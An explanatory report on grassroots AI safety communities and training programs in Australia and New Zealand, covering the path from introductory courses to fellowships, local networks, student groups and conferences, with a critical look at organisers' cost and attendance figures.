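# Grassroots AI safety communities and technical training programs in Australia and New Zealand

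## What are these communities, and where do they fit in AI safety training?

AI safety is research, policy work and organising aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some technical researchers work on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend. Others assume that alignment may fail, and work on testing models for dangerous abilities or limiting the damage a misbehaving model could do. Few employers in Australia and New Zealand hire people for any of this work. The two countries have a small set of volunteer networks, student groups, conferences, part-time courses and shared offices whose organisers try to bring people into the field. Their work is called field-building, as distinct from the research itself.

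Most of the jobs are in the San Francisco Bay Area and London. Anthropic and OpenAI are headquartered in San Francisco. Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, are headquartered in London. Smaller research groups and training programs have settled near them. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office in Shoreditch, houses the model-testing group Apollo Research and several training programs, according to ARENA, which teaches there. In California, the shared offices for safety researchers developed in Berkeley, across the bay from the companies. In *Fundraising for Mox*, Austin found this odd enough to justify opening another in San Francisco. The clustering probably reinforces itself, since fellowships need mentors, mentors live near the labs, and graduates tend to look for work where they trained.

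### The four steps into technical work

The usual path has four steps: an introductory discussion course, hands-on technical training, a mentored research fellowship, and a job. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit training organisation, teaches introductory courses online, and its *Technical AI Safety* course is for people with some technical background. ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is the standard example of hands-on training. The best-known fellowship is MATS, which pairs each fellow with an established researcher (*Frequently asked questions*). Among the other programs at this stage, LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research) puts people into small teams to write a paper, and SPAR matches mentees with mentors for part-time remote projects. People don't have to follow this order, and some skip a step.

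| Step | Program | Time | Place | Prior skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BlueDot, *Technical AI Safety* | 30 hours, over 6 days or 6 weeks | Online | Basic idea of how language models learn |
| 2 | ARENA, ninth round, October–November 2026 | 4–5 weeks, full-time | London | Good Python; linear algebra, calculus, probability |
| 3 | MATS, January–April 2027 | 12 weeks at 40 hours | Berkeley or London; remote case by case | No AI safety experience required; selection tests vary by track |
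| 3 | LASR Labs, January–April 2027 | 13 weeks, full-time | London | No fixed requirement; skills assessment and interview |
| 3 | SPAR, spring 2026 | About three months at 5–20 hours a week | Remote | Varies by project; no research experience required |

The BlueDot course is free. For each unit, participants spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on a two-hour video call with a facilitator. The course covers the main areas of technical work, including interpretability (finding out what computations happen inside a model), evaluations (testing what a model can and will do) and AI control (keeping a model that may be untrustworthy from causing harm). BlueDot strongly recommends taking its broader 25-hour course, *AGI Strategy*, first, and offers a two-hour primer to anyone who lacks the technical basics. BlueDot runs groups across many time zones, so a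 person in Auckland can take the course about as easily as a person in London.

BlueDot says it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that "100s" of them now work on making AI go well. That would be between 1% and 10%, though many of the others may never have wanted a job in the field. Discussion can teach people to follow the arguments, but it gives them little practice in building or taking apart a model. The organisers of TARA, an Australian course designed to provide that practice, make the same criticism of BlueDot. They have an interest in doing so, but BlueDot's own course outline supports their criticism, and BlueDot offers project work as a separate program afterwards.

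Coding starts with ARENA, where participants work in pairs through structured exercises. They build a small transformer, the neural-network design behind current language models, and then learn to study its internal workings. They next spend a week on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding what it does), a week on evaluations and a final week on a research project. For the ninth round, scheduled for 5 October to 6 November 2026, ARENA expected to select around 30 people through an application form, a coding assessment and an interview. Participants who already knew the material could skip the first week, a refresher on neural networks, but the rest was compulsory. ARENA pays no stipend, but it covers flights, visa costs, housing and meals.

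Funding changes at the third step, where MATS pays fellows US$1,600 a week, or US$19,200 for the full program, and covers travel, housing and weekday meals. Fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, write a research plan and present their results at a symposium. Those with a strong project and their mentor's endorsement can apply for a funded extension of six or twelve months. MATS arranges J-1 visas for foreigners who come to Berkeley but gives no visa support for London, so the choice of office matters to applicants from Australia or New Zealand. LASR Labs pays £15,000 towards living costs, covers flights and helps with British visas. Its teams of three or four spend the first week assessing possible projects and the next twelve weeks producing a paper. SPAR is the least disruptive of the three programs, since all of the more than 130 projects it offered in spring 2026 were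 open to people who kept their job or degree.

Sources differ somewhat on how much technical skill the fellowships require. The organisers of TARA wrote in 2025 that MATS requires "substantial hands-on technical expertise". In its call for the January 2027 intake, MATS welcomed technical researchers with no prior machine-learning experience, provided they could show strong reasoning and research potential. The selection process makes these statements easier to reconcile. According to MATS, applicants to the experimental research track may face a three-to-five-hour coding assessment, and mentors then rank the people they would like to work with. An applicant can be accepted without having done ARENA or a similar program, but someone who has spent a month writing this kind of code presumably has better odds.

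The fourth step is a job at an AI company, a government institute or an independent research group. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in the field, and LASR Labs reports 90% for its earlier cohorts. The region has at least one government employer, Australia's AI Safety Institute, which is part of the federal Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The institute's *About us* page lists testing new AI models among its goals.

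### Where someone in Brisbane or Auckland gets stuck

For a software engineer in Brisbane who has finished the BlueDot course in the evenings, the next step is ARENA, which means a month without pay on the other side of the world. ARENA pays for flights and accommodation but doesn't replace lost wages. Full-time employees in Australia and New Zealand are entitled to four weeks of paid annual leave, so even the shorter version of ARENA would use up a year's worth. For a parent of small children, being away from home that long may be a bigger problem than getting the leave.

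Yanni Kyriacos's late 2024 grant proposal, *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*, called ARENA "out of reach for most ANZ talent" for these reasons. Ryan Kidd, an Australian who helps to run MATS, agreed in a comment on the proposal. Conversations with students and software engineers at Australian conferences had persuaded Kidd that a weekend version would be worthwhile for people who could not leave work for a month. Neither was neutral, since Kyriacos was seeking the money and Kidd was an unpaid adviser to Kyriacos's organisation who then funded the whole project. But the obstacle they described follows directly from ARENA's published terms.

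The second step is harder than the third, even though the third takes about three times as long. This is partly because a fellow with a stipend and free housing can afford to resign or take unpaid leave. SPAR also lets people do mentored research from home. And the second step comes early, when the engineer in Brisbane has little evidence of being good at the work and would have to give up a month to find out.

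ARENA puts its teaching materials online and runs a chat group for people studying alone. A survey of 19 people who had just completed TARA, which uses the same materials, suggests that many would not finish this way. TARA's organisers reported that, on average, respondents put their chances of getting through the curriculum unaided at 41.8%, though people fresh from a course they enjoyed may underrate what they could have done without it. There are also shorter residential courses. ML4Good advertised nine-day bootcamps in France for September and October 2026, but it looks for applicants from in or around the host region. It was hoping to add a bootcamp in East Asia.

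The gap has not stopped everyone. In the same comment on Kyriacos's proposal, Kidd wrote that MATS had accepted about 12 Australians, roughly 4% of its alumni, before TARA had taught anyone. That is a respectable share for a country of Australia's size, but it doesn't show how many people gave up after the first step.

TARA now offers the second step on Saturdays in some cities. It had accepted about 75 people across six cities for its first round of 2026 when *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* advertised the last places. Those cities included Brisbane, but none were in New Zealand. For the second round, *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* listed Auckland among twelve target cities, with the final choice depending on the number and strength of applicants. Participants must attend in person, so an engineer in Auckland needs enough other strong applicants from the city.

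### The local groups and who pays for them

Many of the people who built these groups came to AI safety through effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Its members have long given to global health charities, among other causes. Many also came to think that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and that too few people were working to prevent one, so AI safety was a natural place to send volunteers and money. The announcement of the 2026 *EA Summit* in Wellington is typical of the movement's tone, describing the event as a day for people who want to find the most effective ways to help others, including newcomers.

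The AI safety groups have several ties to the effective altruism movement. AI Safety Sydney has its group page on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The organisers of the *AI Safety Unconference*, a meeting for people from around Australia, got the idea when an effective altruism conference returned to Melbourne, and they scheduled their event for the lead-up to it. Zac Broeren, who manages TARA's technical program, was president of the effective altruism group at the University of Melbourne, according to TARA's 2026 call for applicants. When TARA needed a room in Melbourne in 2025, the city's effective altruism group found a company willing to lend one. These ties don't make the AI safety groups branches of the movement. AI Safety Australia and New Zealand describes itself as a group for people interested in preventing existential risk from AI, and it doesn't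 require any other allegiance.

That network (AISANZ) runs meetups and events and offers career advice. It began as a part-time effort by two people. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) is a free 14-week part-time course that started in Sydney and Melbourne in March 2025. The Sydney AI Safety Space (SASS) is a volunteer-run shared office for people working in the field or trying to enter it. EAGxAustralasia is the regional effective altruism conference. *EAGxAustralasia 2026* describes plans for more than 300 people to attend in Melbourne on 27–29 November, in the event's tenth year.

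Their money comes from a short list of funders, most of them overseas:

- Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is a large US philanthropic funder that pays for AI safety work around the world.
- The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), an effective altruism fund, makes grants to individuals and small projects on catastrophic risks, and paid for AISANZ's one full-time post from May 2024.
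- Manifund is a US website where people post grant proposals in public and where "regrantors", individuals with a budget to award at their own judgement, can pick them up, as Kidd did with TARA.
- The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled donor fund, has supported SASS, as has Brayden McLean of Anthropic personally.

A small project may also need a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers grants on its behalf. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, does this for Sydney AI Safety Space.

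### How far to trust the figures

Nearly all the numbers about these groups come from the people who run them, often in funding requests. In early 2025 Kyriacos appealed for funds to stop AISANZ from falling back on volunteers alone. In the appeal, Kyriacos estimated that a careers conference may have led to more than 100 new connections, assuming each person there met at least three others. The report on TARA's first course also includes a request for funding partners, and the fullest account of SASS is a grant application.

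The groups are also small. TARA's first course had 21 participants, so one person's change of plans moves a percentage by almost five points, and by more when only some of them answer a later survey. The large overseas programs MATS and LASR Labs publish their placement rates to attract applicants, but they choose people who already want to work in AI safety, some of whom would have found jobs in the field anyway. A placement rate therefore doesn't measure a program's counterfactual impact, which is how much it changed what its participants went on to do.

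The organisers do publish some less favourable results. TARA's report describes a student who became less motivated to work in AI safety, mainly because the material was hard, and acknowledges that the program gave graduates too little help with what to do next.

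## What do the volunteer networks and student groups do?

People in the region who want to meet others interested in AI safety can start with a monthly pub meetup, a campus reading group or an email newsletter. Volunteers run most of these, and many have some link to AISANZ, the regional network.

### How AISANZ grew

Chris Leong and Yanni Kyriacos founded AISANZ and at first ran it in their spare time, usually for less than ten hours a week between them. It isn't clear when they started, because in the early 2025 funding proposal Kyriacos dated the part-time period from 2022 in one place and 2021 in another. An undated directory entry for AI Safety Australia and New Zealand lists Leong as the only organiser, with local groups in Sydney and Melbourne, so Leong may have begun alone.

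The two founders spent those years trying more than 15 kinds of event to see what people would attend, from casual meetups to unconferences, where the attendees set the program. They also held two retreats, facilitated at least three introductory courses, opened chapters in Brisbane and Melbourne, and ran two advocacy campaigns with the charity Good Ancestors. Working a few hours a week, they had built an audience of 118 newsletter subscribers and 294 Facebook group members by the end of 2023.

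Kyriacos then became full-time director, and Leong moved on to other interests. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the director's post from May 2024 to May 2025. Michael Kerrison was director by 2026, when AI Safety ANZ applied for travel grants for a New Zealand conference. According to the application, Coefficient Giving had paid more than 100,000 (currency unstated) towards salaries and overheads over 18 months.

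The application names one other employee, Emma Humphrey, who works part-time as New Zealand manager, but it doesn't include a full staff list or the network's total membership. Humphrey says AISANZ helps industry leaders and academics find funding and training in AI safety and "Responsible AI", which is broader than the focus on existential risk in Leong's directory entry.

### Meetups, calls and newsletters

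The fullest account of AISANZ's work covers 3 May 2024 to 27 March 2025, when Kyriacos was its only employee. In *AI Safety*, a longer version of the funding proposal, Kyriacos explained the purpose of each activity.

| Activity | Purpose | Reported result, May 2024–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Newsletter | Pass on jobs, courses, events and grants | Subscribers rose from 118 to 454 |
| LinkedIn and Facebook | Same, plus daily discussion on Facebook | LinkedIn followers rose from 0 to 749; Facebook members from 478 to over 700 |
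| Monthly city meetups | Give newcomers an informal way to meet people | Over 350 participants in six cities over nine months |
| Online networking | Connect people across the two countries | 43 attendees over four sessions |
| Career calls | Help people make a concrete plan to change jobs | About 45 calls |
| Hiring question-and-answer sessions | Put job seekers in touch with hiring managers | 19 live attendees and 89 recording views across two sessions |

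The audience figures overlap, since one person can subscribe to the newsletter and follow both social media pages. Kyriacos credited the growth to having a full-time director. That is plausible for the newsletter, which had 118 subscribers when Kyriacos went full-time and nearly four times as many 11 months later. It's less convincing for the Facebook group, which had already grown from 294 members to 478 before then.

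The meetups took place in Sydney, Melbourne, Canberra, Brisbane, Auckland and Wellington. *Melbourne, Australia*, a notice by dual-salmon on the chat service Discord, advertised the first Melbourne meetup, on 27 August 2024. Two volunteers would be at the Clyde Hotel from 6 to 9 pm, with signs to help people find them. The talk would be informal and cover careers and training, and people needed no prior knowledge. The organisers had picked a pub with plenty of space and vegan food, and said nobody had to drink. They planned to hold another meetup on the last Tuesday of every month.

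Kyriacos reported about 75 calls in total over ten months. About 45 were for career advice, or roughly one a week, while about 17 concerned volunteering and community involvement and about 13 were with prospective partners. Kyriacos planned to check after six and twelve months whether the people who received career advice had changed jobs, but had no results to report by March 2025.

The hiring sessions reached most of their audience through recordings. The session for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, had 14 live attendees, and 31 people watched it later. Kyriacos wrote that it contributed to more than 65 applications from the region. At most 45 of those applicants could have watched the session, so at least 20 must have heard about the job some other way, perhaps from the newsletter. The session for SPAR, the remote mentoring program, had five live attendees and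 58 recording views. The series also helped one candidate reach a work trial at the non-profit Sage. Kyriacos then dropped the series because it took too much time for an organisation with one employee, even though 12 volunteers were by then coordinating meetups, editing the newsletter and helping to plan TARA.

AISANZ also encourages its audience to take part in government consultations. In 2024–25 it made its own submissions to inquiries on AI and publicised Good Ancestors' online events on proposed regulation. The two best-attended events drew 23 and 21 people. To test how accessible politicians were, Kyriacos emailed 21 and got meetings with four.

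On 20 August 2026, both houses of the federal Parliament agreed to set up a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The committee asked for public submissions by 14 September. AISANZ ran an online panel to explain the committee's 13 questions and help people start writing. The speakers came from Good Ancestors, the Uniting Church, the Gradient Institute (a non-profit AI research body) and Global Shield, which lobbies governments on catastrophic risks. *Sydney Watch Party* (Sydney AI Safety Space, 2026) reports that 26 people watched together at the shared office in Chippendale. The number of people who then sent a submission would be a better measure of the panel's value than attendance.

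### How much does a connection cost?

Kyriacos claimed in the proposal that the city meetups had created "> 700 AI Safety connections" at no more than $6 each, for a total of $3,600 on food, drink and marketing. Dividing $3,600 by 700 gives about $5.14 per connection. The budget is in US dollars, but Kyriacos didn't say which currency the $3,600 was in.

An earlier post by Kyriacos has the working for a previous version of this estimate, when the meetups had been running for eight months in five cities. Each meetup drew about ten people, of whom about half were new:

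- 5 cities × 5 newcomers × 8 months = 200 newcomers
- 200 newcomers × 3 connections each = 600 connections
- 40 meetups × $75 for food and drink + $600 for marketing = $3,600
- $3,600 ÷ 600 connections = $6 per connection

Kyriacos estimated the number of connections by assuming that each newcomer made three, rather than by counting them. Kyriacos thought the true number was probably higher because people also met others when they came back. But the method can also overcount, because if two newcomers meet, it counts their relationship twice. Kyriacos also didn't define a connection, so a five-minute chat about somebody's job counts as much as meeting a future collaborator.

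The later claim covers nine months, six cities and more than 350 participants. Seven hundred connections among 350 people would be two each, a more cautious assumption than before, but the spending is still $3,600. If all six cities had held a meetup every month, the same rates would give a total of $4,650, or about $6.60 per connection. The real figure could be lower, since some cities may have started late or skipped months.

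The calculation excludes Kyriacos's salary, which matters far more. The proposal doesn't state what Kyriacos earned in those nine months or how much of the job was spent on meetups, but it requests US$96,000 for the following year. At that rate, nine months would cost US$72,000. The table below adds different shares of that sum to the $3,600, treating both as US dollars.

| Share of director's time spent on meetups | Total cost | Cost per connection (700) | Cost per participant (350) |
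|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in the original claim | $3,600 | $5 | $10 |
| 10% | $10,800 | $15 | $31 |
| 25% | $21,600 | $31 | $62 |
| 50% | $39,600 | $57 | $113 |

These totals exclude the time of the volunteers, who booked the venues, paid for the food and claimed the money back, and greeted people at the door. Kyriacos acknowledged that the meetups could not have happened without them. If 40 meetups each had one host and lasted three hours, like the Melbourne event, hosting them would take 120 hours, excluding planning.

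The cost per participant is more useful than the cost per connection, because organisers can count the people who come to a pub. Spending $10 per person on food and marketing is cheap, and $31 or even $62 might still be good value if a few participants later did useful work. The cost per connection also depends on an assumption about how people interacted at the event, so it looks more precise than it is.

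Kyriacos estimated that the 43 attendees of four online networking sessions made between 110 and 215 unique connections, at a cost of $0.93 to $1.82 each. If attendees were spread evenly over the sessions and nobody came twice, there were only about 210 possible pairs, so the upper estimate would require practically everyone to have met everyone else in their session. The lower estimate, about half of all possible pairs, is easier to believe.

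### Groups in the Australian cities

AISANZ's meetups overlap with local groups, some of which date from its part-time years. Leong organises AI Safety Sydney, which advertises on Facebook and shares a mailing list with AISANZ. The group's Forum page lists past events including an online careers session with data scientists and an evening on philanthropy in The Rocks. Sydney also has SASS, the shared office that hosted the watch party.

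AI Safety Melbourne holds social dinners, talks, discussions and hackathons (short events where teams build something) for people at any level of experience. Its members have also worked on submissions to government. Its page on the Effective Altruism Forum lists 16 past events, including one at a public library in North Melbourne. It is unclear how many of these took place after AISANZ began its own meetups in the city.

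There are fewer records for the other cities. Brisbane has had an AISANZ chapter since the part-time years and held monthly meetups in 2024–25. In Canberra, Leong arranged a dinner near the Australian National University (ANU) while in town for an EAGx conference. Leong's *Casual AI safety meetup* was a joint event with the city and university effective altruism groups, and AISANZ later added Canberra to its monthly schedule. Perth was not one of the six meetup cities, but a small group there meets for informal Friday lunches on or near university campuses.

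Kyriacos reported attendance only as a total for all the cities and an average of about ten people per meetup, so a large group in Sydney could hide a struggling one elsewhere. Kyriacos's target for the following year was at least ten people a month in each of seven cities, which would have made weak groups easier to spot.

### PauseAI Australia

AISANZ mostly tries to help people find work in AI safety. PauseAI Australia, part of an international movement, wants people to pressure politicians. *In-person AI safety communities*, a directory last updated in March 2026, describes the movement as helping the public understand the existential risk from AI and demand that leaders build "a pause button".

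Volunteers founded PauseAI Australia in 2025. In a grant application the following year, the group reported a core team of four directors and six other regular volunteers, with organisers in Canberra, Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Perth. Together they put in about 45 hours a week. None of the original seven volunteers had a background in advocacy, and they taught themselves to lobby.

The group says it has met more than 20 federal and state politicians from the major parties. It also coordinated five senators' signatures on the Superintelligence Statement, a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support. It referred OpenAI to the Australian Federal Police and the Attorney-General, which led to an article in *Information Age*, a technology industry publication. Its other media work produced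 four more articles.

It is harder to tell how much this affected policy, because the meetings and signatures are better evidence of access to politicians than of influence over them. PauseAI Australia campaigned for more than a year for a national AI safety institute focused on existential risk. The government has since opened an institute, and PauseAI Australia says one of the institute's three stated aims concerns catastrophic and existential risk. But Good Ancestors and AISANZ were also calling for action on AI safety, and the government may have had its own reasons for opening the institute.

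The group funded itself until 2026. One volunteer has given AU$100 a week since January 2026, a director contributed a thousand dollars, and the others cover their own costs. Its first grant was US$5,000 to send volunteers to PauseCon, a gathering in London where they could learn from more experienced campaigners. The group then reduced the number of travellers from two to one, at an expected cost of about US$3,000. In return for the grant, it promised to train its other volunteers within four weeks and arrange at least ten meetings with members of parliament within six months.

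The career groups and the campaigners overlap somewhat. The notice for AISANZ's first Melbourne meetup went up in a PauseAI channel, under a heading that covered both protests and meetups. While director of AISANZ, Kyriacos publicly called for a global moratorium on superintelligence until there was a consensus in favour of building it. But the two kinds of group can want different things from the same recruit. A careers adviser would probably be pleased if a software engineer from Brisbane got a safety job at Anthropic or OpenAI, while PauseAI is campaigning to halt those companies' most advanced work.

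### University groups

The clearest example of an Australian student group devoted to AI safety is the Queensland AI Safety Initiative (QuASI) at the University of Queensland. It runs discussions, reading groups and research projects for students interested in the technical or policy side of the field. It calls its reading groups "fellowships", but they are much less demanding than MATS or LASR Labs.

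QuASI's *Reading Fellowships* describes an eight-week technical fellowship. Participants meet on campus for two hours a week, reading research papers in silence for the first hour and discussing them for the second. QuASI provides dinner and requires no preparation. Topics include deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, and red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A technical background helps but isn't required.

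This format helps students with assignments due, since everyone arrives at the discussion having just read the same thing. It also limits how much they can cover. The eight sessions total 16 hours, about half the length of BlueDot's technical course, and involve no coding, so a student would still need something like ARENA or TARA afterwards. QuASI advertised a deadline of 9 March without giving the year, so it's unclear from the notice whether the program ran in 2026.

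Evidence of recent activity is firmer at the University of Melbourne, though the group there is an effective altruism club. Its eight-week Scholars Program took applications in both semesters of 2026, according to notices from the student union, UMSU, including *Scholars Program (Applications Open)* (2026). Participants spend about two hours a week on readings and discussion. The topics include global health, animal welfare and the long-term future, and AI comes up alongside climate change as a possible cause of catastrophe. Some students may discover AI safety this way, but not all of them should be counted as AI safety trainees.

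Melbourne also has a club called Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development (RAID). The aims UMSU lists for it include teaching students to build AI tools for fields such as medicine and law, preparing them for competitions and debating the ethics, but not preventing catastrophe. The two clubs nevertheless held a letter-writing workshop on AI safety in May 2025, at which Greg Sadler, the chief executive of Good Ancestors, advised students on how to write to their political representatives, as advertised in UMSU's *AI Safety Political Advocacy* (2025).

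Elsewhere the clubs focus either on effective altruism or on AI in general. ANU's effective altruism club holds regular events and helps members plan careers that do good, according to ANUSA's *Effective Altruism*. The University of Sydney's AI association offers workshops, hackathons and guest lectures, and USU's *Sydney University Artificial Intelligence Association* mentions responsible use as one interest among several. The University of Western Australia's club mainly aims to make students "AI-ready for their careers", according to UWA Student Guild's *UWA Artificial Intelligence Club*. It is unclear whether ANU, Monash or the University of New South Wales had a dedicated AI safety group in 2026.

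All student groups lose their leaders to graduation, but on the available evidence the two Melbourne clubs have lasted longest. The Responsible AI Development Club (RAID) was holding coffee catch-ups in second semester 2023, according to its Forum page, and was still active for the 2025 workshop. The effective altruism club has continued since Zac Broeren, now of TARA, stepped down as president in 2024. Its Scholars Program probably helps. Committee members or former participants lead the discussions, so each intake produces people who know how to run the next one.

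Outside help can also make a handover easier. In early 2026 an employer advertised for a *Community Programs Manager* to run effective altruism programs in Australia and coach the organisers of local groups. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* gives a Canadian example that is more specific to AI safety. The founders, at the University of British Columbia, planned for their successors to join the Pathfinder Fellowship, which had helped the founders with planning and funding applications. They also recommended recruiting organisers through existing clubs and having a website so that students could find the group by searching for it.

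QuASI may have more trouble replacing its leaders than the Melbourne clubs do. It relies on members with AI safety research experience to lead its discussions, and a university may have only a few such students at a time.

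## What do EAGx and the AI safety conferences add?

Meetups and reading groups mostly introduce newcomers to people in their own city. Over a day or a weekend at a conference, they can meet people from the rest of the region, and sometimes researchers and employers from overseas. The largest conference, EAGxAustralasia, is an effective altruism event where AI safety is one topic among many. Volunteers, universities and research institutes have also started smaller events on AI safety alone.

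### How an EAGx works

The Centre for Effective Altruism funds and supports EAGx conferences around the world, while local organisers choose the program and admit attendees. According to Fodor and Tidmarsh, who served on the 2023 committee, Australia has had one every year since 2016 except during the pandemic in 2020 and 2021.

People apply through a form that takes 5 to 15 minutes. For *EAGxAustralasia 2026*, the organisers gave priority to applicants from the region and welcomed both newcomers and people already working in the movement. They suggested an optional donation of about A$200, or A$60 for students and people short of money, and offered some help with travel. Admission is only mildly selective. Fodor and Sarre's *Report and data for EAGxAustralia 2023* reports that the organisers accepted 317 of 361 applicants, or 88%.

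A week or two before the event, attendees get access to the Swapcard app. They write a profile saying what they do and what they can offer, then browse other people's profiles and request one-to-one meetings. Talks, workshops and group meetups run alongside these meetings from Friday evening to Sunday.

The organisers care more about the meetings than the talks. Hutton and Loughhead wrote in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective* that they expect fewer than half of attendees to be in a session at any given time, so they ran fewer sessions and tried to make each one better. Meetings also suit career questions. For example, a software engineer considering MATS can ask a former fellow about the application and get an answer that fits the engineer's background. The organisers also favour meetings because the Centre for Effective Altruism uses new connections per dollar as a key measure of an EAGx.

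In 2025 the organisers replaced the Friday keynote, which had drawn few members of the public, with an organisation fair. A representative of each organisation first had 30 to 45 seconds on stage to explain its work and why people might want to talk to them, and then everyone went into the fair together. This is probably the most useful part of the weekend for somebody who doesn't yet know which groups exist.

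Newcomers can still struggle. A third of registrants in 2025 signed up for a buddy scheme, which mostly paired less experienced people with more experienced ones, but a significant number of pairs never met. Hutton and Loughhead know of at least one inexperienced attendee who had a bad time and probably shouldn't have been there, although several other newcomers had a very good time. Hutton and Loughhead were also still unsure how to explain one-to-one meetings to people who don't read the handbook.

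### Attendance, cost and staffing

| | 2023, Melbourne | 2024, Sydney | 2025, Melbourne | 2026, Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 361 | 371 | – | – |
| Attendance | 279 | 259 | 242 | Over 300 planned |
| Organisers | 23 | 4 | 6 | – |
| Organiser hours | 2,440 | 1,450 | 1,580 | – |
| Cost per head, without travel support | A$577 | A$655 | A$683 | – |
| Overall rating (out of 10) | 8.63 | 8.72 | – | – |
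| Food rating (out of 10) | 7.75 | 7.31 | 8.41 | – |

The 2023 figures for applications, attendance and overall rating come from Fodor and Sarre, and the 2024 ones from Loughhead, Hutton and colleagues. The other figures up to 2025 come from Hutton and Loughhead. The 2023 rating is the average likelihood that attendees would recommend the event, so it may not be strictly comparable with the 2024 rating. The 2026 attendance figure is the organisers' plan from before the event.

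Hutton and Loughhead's lowest cost figure, A$577, is consistent with Fodor and Sarre's report that direct spending in 2023 was about A$160,000 for 279 people, or A$573 each. The 2024 figure is less certain. Loughhead and colleagues originally reported A$749.50 per person. The later figure of A$655 accounts for a goods and services tax refund, but a 10% saving would explain only about A$75 of the A$95 difference.

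Multiplying cost per head by attendance gives a total cost of about A$161,000 in 2023, A$170,000 in 2024 and A$165,000 in 2025. The conference cost roughly the same each year, and the cost per head rose mainly because fewer people came. Funding didn't limit the 2024 conference, as the team had a grant of A$303,837 for costs other than staff and travel support, and by 9 December it had spent A$128,509 of a planned A$223,700.

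Fodor and Sarre also calculated that each new connection made in 2023 cost US$63, including travel grants and ticket income. Attendees reported an average of 7.31 new connections. They compared the cost with an average of US$152 for EAGx conferences in 2022, but the 2022 figure also covers organisers' and staff time. The 2023 figure is far above the $6 that Kyriacos claimed for AISANZ's pub meetups, though it is at least based on connections that attendees reported themselves.

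Before 2024, a succession of ad hoc committees ran the conference. Effective Altruism Australia then took it over, and four people organised it in about 1,000 fewer hours than the 23 organisers had needed the year before. The change made it easier to reclaim tax, keep files and own equipment. For example, after borrowed laptops caused trouble in 2024, the team bought three of its own for about the price of one weekend's hire.

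Hutton, Loughhead and the content lead, Will Horan, all stayed for a second year, so the new team avoided the annual loss of experience that student groups face. But it now depends heavily on a few people. Hutton alone worked about 540 of the 1,580 hours in 2025.

The smaller team hasn't reversed the fall in attendance. It aimed for 300 people in 2024 and got 259, and attendance fell slightly again in 2025. Hutton and Loughhead found it hard to tell which marketing worked, although they credited LinkedIn outreach with bringing in seven people who wouldn't otherwise have come, at a cost of about A$160 each. In 2025, a website error closed applications early. The organisers noticed in the morning, New Zealand time, but the overseas staff who ran the site didn't fix it until late that evening.

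### How much of EAGx is about AI safety?

No published figure seems to exist for the share of sessions or attendees concerned with AI safety. Hutton and Loughhead listed the six sessions that attendees praised most often in 2025. These covered operations work, mental health, businesses that donate to charity, aid to the Pacific, mid-career changes and policy advocacy, but not technical AI safety.

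This is only weak evidence that the conference had little AI safety content. A talk on mental health appeals to almost everyone, so it can get more mentions than a talk on interpretability that 20 people loved. The sessions on advocacy and changing careers could also help someone who wants to move into AI safety.

A separate AI safety event held just before the 2023 EAGx drew 41 people, equal to 15% of EAGx attendance that year. Some of them may have gone home before the main conference, and other EAGx attendees with the same interest may have been unable to take Friday off, but the figure also suggests that people focused on AI safety were a sizeable minority at EAGx. A newcomer would probably find them more easily by searching Swapcard profiles than by following the program.

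### The Melbourne unconferences and the careers conference

That event was the 2023 AI Safety Unconference. Its organisers decided only six weeks beforehand to hold it, hoping to attract people already travelling to EAGx. It took place at the University of Melbourne on Friday 22 September, the day EAGx opened. (*What we learned from running an Australian AI Safety Unconference* gives the month as October, evidently by mistake.) Jo Small ran the project and Alexander Saeri managed it, with help from AISANZ and AI Safety Melbourne.

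Attendees spent the first 90 minutes meeting each other, eating lunch and setting the program. They wrote session titles on sticky notes, grouped similar ideas and found volunteers to lead them. Each person had three votes, and the organisers gave rooms to the most popular sessions. People could move between sessions whenever they liked.

The day cost about A$1,850, or A$45 per attendee, paid from a A$2,000 gift from Soroush Pour. The 20 people who answered a feedback survey rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.75 out of 10 on average. Some wanted more structure, expert facilitation or a way to stay in touch. The organisers also noticed that there were about eight men for every woman. At EAGx the following year, 27% of attendees were women, which is much better but still unbalanced.

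The 2023 unconference was free, and people could arrive late or leave early. The next one, on 28 November 2025, had about 50 places, and Kerrison's *AI Safety Unconference, Melbourne 2025* (2025) described admission as "highly selective". Applicants needed to know the basics of AI safety and be working in the field or moving into it. Successful applicants bought a ticket, with a discount for those who needed one. The event was at Melbourne Connect and finished half an hour before EAGx started in the same building. Someone who had just finished an introductory course might have got in, but EAGx was a better fit for people who were only curious.

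Selling tickets may have been a sensible response to no-shows. About 60 people registered in 2023, but only 41 turned up. AISANZ's 2024 careers conference had 90 registrations and 55 to 57 attendees. By contrast, 259 of the 278 people who registered for EAGx in 2024 collected a badge.

The careers conference was probably the best match for someone deciding whether to enter the field, since it dealt with AI safety jobs rather than research or effective altruism as a whole. Its results are hard to judge because Kyriacos's estimate of new connections can count the same pair twice, as with the meetups. If 55 people make three connections each, the total is 165, but that is only about 83 pairs if every pair is counted twice. AISANZ later advertised *AI Safety New Zealand Conference 2026* as that country's first.

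### The AI Safety Forums in Sydney

Universities and research institutes led the Australian AI Safety Forum, first held at the University of Sydney on 7–8 November 2024, but community groups were also involved. According to Gradient Institute's *Australian AI Safety Forum 2024* (2024), the organising committee included Saeri and Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, and Ryan Kidd of MATS spoke. The funders included Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and several parts of the university.

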